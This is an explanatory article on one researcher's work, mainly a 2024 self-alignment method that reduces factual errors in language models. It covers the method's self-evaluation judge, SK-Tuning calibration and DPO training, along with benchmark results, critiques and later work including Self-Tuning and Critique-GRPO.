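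*Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples* describes a way to align a model with fewer than 100 examples. In each of several rounds, the model gets relevant examples in its prompt, writes more like them, and then trains on what it wrote. This improved results on tests of safety, truthfulness and following instructions. Hongyi Guo is the first author and Zhang the fifth. The paper is separate from the similarly titled factuality paper by Zhang of CUHK systems engineering.

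In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, one language model writes prompts that expose another's weaknesses, and the other model trains on the prompts it handled badly. Rui Zheng is the first author and Zhang is the fourth. The researchers proved that, under their assumptions, the process converges to a Nash equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing its strategy alone. In safety experiments, both models got better at handling new cases.

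## The other Xiaoying Zhang: factuality research with Helen Meng and Tencent AI Lab

The Zhang in systems engineering at CUHK first worked on task bots, which are chatbots that carry out tasks for their users. Zhang's thesis deals with three ways these bots fail after release. Users phrase requests in ways the training data don't cover. Businesses add services, such as delivery, that the bot can't handle. And bots hallucinate, for example by telling a customer that a café is open until 10 pm when it closes at 8. For each problem, Zhang looked for a remedy that needs little or no human labelling.

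### From task bots to language models

SL-Agent, the system from the 2022 paper, learns from conversations after release so that it can handle unfamiliar requests. Zhang and colleagues created examples of bad replies for its reward model by altering good ones in five ways, such as repeating the previous reply or leaving out part of the answer. The bot's success rate on hotel tasks rose from 29.5% to 39.5% after it learned from 45 simulated conversations, but only to 33.5% after 30 conversations with real people.

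In *SGP-TOD*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2023) built a bot for new services without any training. They gave a general language model a prompt listing the details it had to collect from the user, along with 10 to 20 sample exchanges. A developer can add a service by editing this prompt. The bot outperformed earlier systems that had no training data for the task and several that had a few examples.

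### How a model checks its own facts

*Self-Alignment for Factuality* came out of Zhang's internship at Tencent AI Lab and was presented in 2024 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. It deals with cases where a model has the relevant knowledge but sometimes gives a false answer. For example, a model asked several times for someone's birthday might get the date right only some of the time. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model may be better at recognising such errors than at avoiding them.

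Their method first samples 30 answers to a prompt. For a long answer, GPT-3.5 splits the text into single claims and turns each claim into a question. A copy of the language model then receives the question with the claim as a proposed answer and chooses between "True" and "False". The probability it gives to "True" is the claim's score, and the average over all claims is the answer's score.

The paper illustrates this with a biography of the baseball player Jesse Foppert:

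| Claim | Score |
|---|---|
| Foppert is a former Major League Baseball pitcher | 0.87 |
| Foppert was born on July 20, 1980 | 0.10 |
| Foppert was born in Los Angeles | 0.08 |
| Foppert was born in Pennsylvania | 0.95 |

These four claims average 0.50. The whole biography scores 0.82 in the paper's diagram, presumably because it has further claims that the diagram omits. Another sampled biography, in which Foppert is an American singer, scores 0.21. The baseball biography therefore becomes the preferred answer in a pair, and the singer biography becomes the rejected one.

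With Llama 2, the researchers put the top half of the answers in the preferred group and paired each with every answer in the bottom half. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 pairs per prompt, less any ties. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, DPO minimises

−log σ(β log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log[π(l)/π₀(l)])

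Here π is the probability the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The setting β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

A single pair is a crude training signal because DPO raises the probability of the whole preferred text, including the errors. The preferred biography of Foppert still has the wrong birthday and city. The method depends on other pairs, in which biographies with the right details tend to score higher. In the paper's illustration, the trained model gives Foppert's correct date and place of birth, July 10, 1980, in Reading, Pennsylvania.

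### Training the judge

Without further training, the judging model was overconfident. The method uses the scores only to rank answers, but averaging overconfident scores can produce a wrong ranking. Suppose one biography has two claims that are each 50% likely to be true, and another has claims that are 90% and 20% likely. The second has the higher average, at 55%. A judge that scores these claims 0.9, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.3 puts the claims in the right order but ranks the first biography higher, with an average of 0.9 against 0.625.

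Zhang and colleagues therefore added SK-Tuning (self-knowledge tuning), which trains the judge on the model's own right and wrong answers. They took 49,862 prompts from Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and sampled 30 answers to each. A smaller language model checked whether each answer meant the same as a reference answer. The judge then learned to prefer "True" for the correct answers and "False" for the rest, using the loss

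−log σ(log π(right label) − log π(wrong label))

Since σ(log a − log b) = a/(a + b), this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the judge gives to the right label, counting only the two options. Suppose the judge can't tell a group of answers apart, and two-thirds of them are true. If it gives each a score of p, its average loss is −⅔ log p − ⅓ log(1 − p), which is lowest when p is ⅔. The loss therefore encourages calibration, meaning that answers scored 0.67 are true about 67% of the time.

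The researchers also kept duplicate answers, which affects how confident the judge becomes. In their example, the model names the first album by the band Westlife correctly in 20 of 30 samples, and gives one wrong title six times and another four times. Two-thirds of the training examples are therefore true, but removing duplicates would leave only one true answer out of three, and the judge would learn that the model is right less often than it is. When the researchers removed duplicates, the judge became underconfident at scores below 0.7.

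Despite its name, the method is not fully self-contained. It needs no labelled answers from the target task, but SK-Tuning uses reference answers to more than 82,000 prompts, and GPT-3.5 prepares the claims.

### Tests on TruthfulQA and BioGEN

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and BioGEN contains requests for short biographies. The researchers tested the 7-billion-parameter versions of the original Llama and Llama 2. The main competing method was FactTune-MC, which also uses DPO but scores claims by how consistently the model repeats them. DoLa picks words by comparing predictions from the model's different layers.

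The table gives percentages for Llama 2. The last four rows are versions of self-alignment with different ways of choosing the preferred answers.

| Method | Multiple choice: correct | Short answers: true | Short answers: true and informative | Biographies: correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.9 | 50.4 | 39.0 | 40.5 |
| DoLa | 31.1 | 47.5 | 42.6 | 39.0 |
| FactTune-MC | – | – | – | 42.7 |
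| Largest group of answers with the same meaning | 42.5 | 44.4 | 42.3 | – |
| Most consistent answer, chosen by GPT-3.5 | 40.6 | 44.7 | 43.8 | – |
| Judge without SK-Tuning | 43.2 | 44.5 | 41.1 | 42.7 |
| Judge with SK-Tuning | 44.1 | 55.1 | 53.4 | 46.5 |

SK-Tuning accounts for most of the benefit on open-ended answers. Without it, self-evaluation did slightly worse than the two consistency methods at giving answers that were both true and informative, and all three methods lowered the share of Llama 2's short answers that were true. Their combined scores rose only because the model gave fewer uninformative replies. The consistency methods also had no access to the reference answers used in SK-Tuning, so the comparison doesn't show that self-evaluation is inherently better.

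The multiple-choice gain is weak evidence of DPO's effect. With SK-Tuning alone, the judge picked the right option 44.0% of the time on a slightly larger set of the same questions, so the aligned model was hardly better than its judge.

Llama 2's biographies averaged 12.1 correct claims after training, up from 8.8, and 14.4 false ones, up from 12.7, so the proportion of correct claims rose. The original Llama made more correct claims and fewer false ones, and its share of correct claims rose from 30.7% to 38.3%. GPT-4 compared 100 of the Llama 2 biographies with FactTune-MC's and rated the new method's more factual in 72 cases and less factual in 26.

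The researchers also tested how often the judge scored a correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Test | Without SK-Tuning | With SK-Tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 79.8% | 84.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 71.7% | 75.7% |
| MMLU (57 school and professional subjects) | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| MedQA (US medical licensing exam) | 52.8% | 60.4% |
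| TruthfulQA | 51.3% | 59.0% |

On CommonsenseQA they also plotted the judge's confidence against how often it was right. SK-Tuning removed much of the overconfidence.

### Errors the model believes

One objection is that a model can't use its own judgement to correct a falsehood it rates as very likely true. If it scores a common myth at 0.95, answers that repeat the myth will tend to be preferred in their pairs, and DPO will make them more likely.

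The paper has some evidence for this. The judge did worst on TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions, where even with SK-Tuning it was only 9 percentage points better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues also examined 100 false answers that Llama 2 gave after alignment. Some accepted a false premise, such as the claim that Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent paper had confirmed a link between a vaccine and autism. Others repeated superstitions about black cats, gave a definite answer to a question that had none, or took a side on a debatable one. In some cases the model lacked the knowledge.

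The researchers suspected that the model had picked up many of these errors from its original training text, and suggested further training on data labelled by people. They didn't report how the judge scored the 100 answers, so it's unclear how many were confident mistakes and how many were errors that the judge had detected but DPO had failed to remove.

Later research strengthens the objection. The method is meant for cases where the model has the right knowledge, but *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) showed that models can be highly certain of a false answer even in those cases. Zhang and colleagues had expected their method to work better with larger models, and it still might, but *HACK* (2025) found that such errors persist in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

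### Later work on self-generated feedback

Researchers still disagree about which internal signal is best. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) returned to consistency between samples, citing evidence that it is better calibrated than self-evaluation. They also criticised the 2024 method's reliance on GPT-3.5. Their method beat one trained with outside fact-checks by an average of 1.95 percentage points, though one of the two models they tested also made far fewer claims after training. They didn't compare their method with SK-Tuning because, they said, its code was unavailable.

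Other groups reintroduced outside evidence. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) also had the model judge its own statements, but against external sources. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) sampled claims from the base model and checked them against Wikipedia before training began. They then rewarded the model for including the verified facts and for avoiding doubtful claims. This avoids most of the work of searching for evidence during training, and it keeps myths that Wikipedia contradicts off the list of verified facts, even when the model is confident in them.

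*Do I Really Know?* (2026) points to two more risks. It found that self-consistency and a method that trains models to decline unfamiliar questions reduced false answers mainly by making models answer less often, which also eliminated many correct answers. Zhang and colleagues largely avoided this, since their Llama 2 model still answered 99% of the biography prompts. The 2026 paper also describes how careless training on a model's self-checks can teach the model the errors those checks refute.

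*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers gave a small Qwen model well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. This would be a problem for anyone repeating the 2024 procedure with the aligned model as the next judge. In the thesis, Zhang raises a related worry about model collapse, where models trained repeatedly on generated data get steadily worse.

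### New knowledge and written criticism

Self-evaluation can't supply facts the model never learned. During the Tencent internship, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Self-Tuning*, published in the Findings of ACL 2025. They first trained a model on documents together with exercises generated automatically from the text, such as filling in blanks and explaining the topic from memory, and then on new documents without exercises. After training on new Wikipedia biographies, Llama 2 answered 31.5% of questions about them exactly right, compared with 11.6% under the best competing method.

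Zhang's work with Meng then turned to reasoning. *Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average. If every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from the scores. Critique-GRPO gives the model written criticism of its failed attempts, has it try again, and trains it on the original attempts and a selection of the new ones.

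When a model wrote its own criticism, it solved 66.7% of the problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 16.7 percentage points more than with GRPO. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about five problems. Across eight reasoning tests, Qwen3-8B's average gain over GRPO was about 4.5 points.

The paper appeared in the proceedings of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Zhang is first author and project lead, and lists CUHK and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as affiliations.
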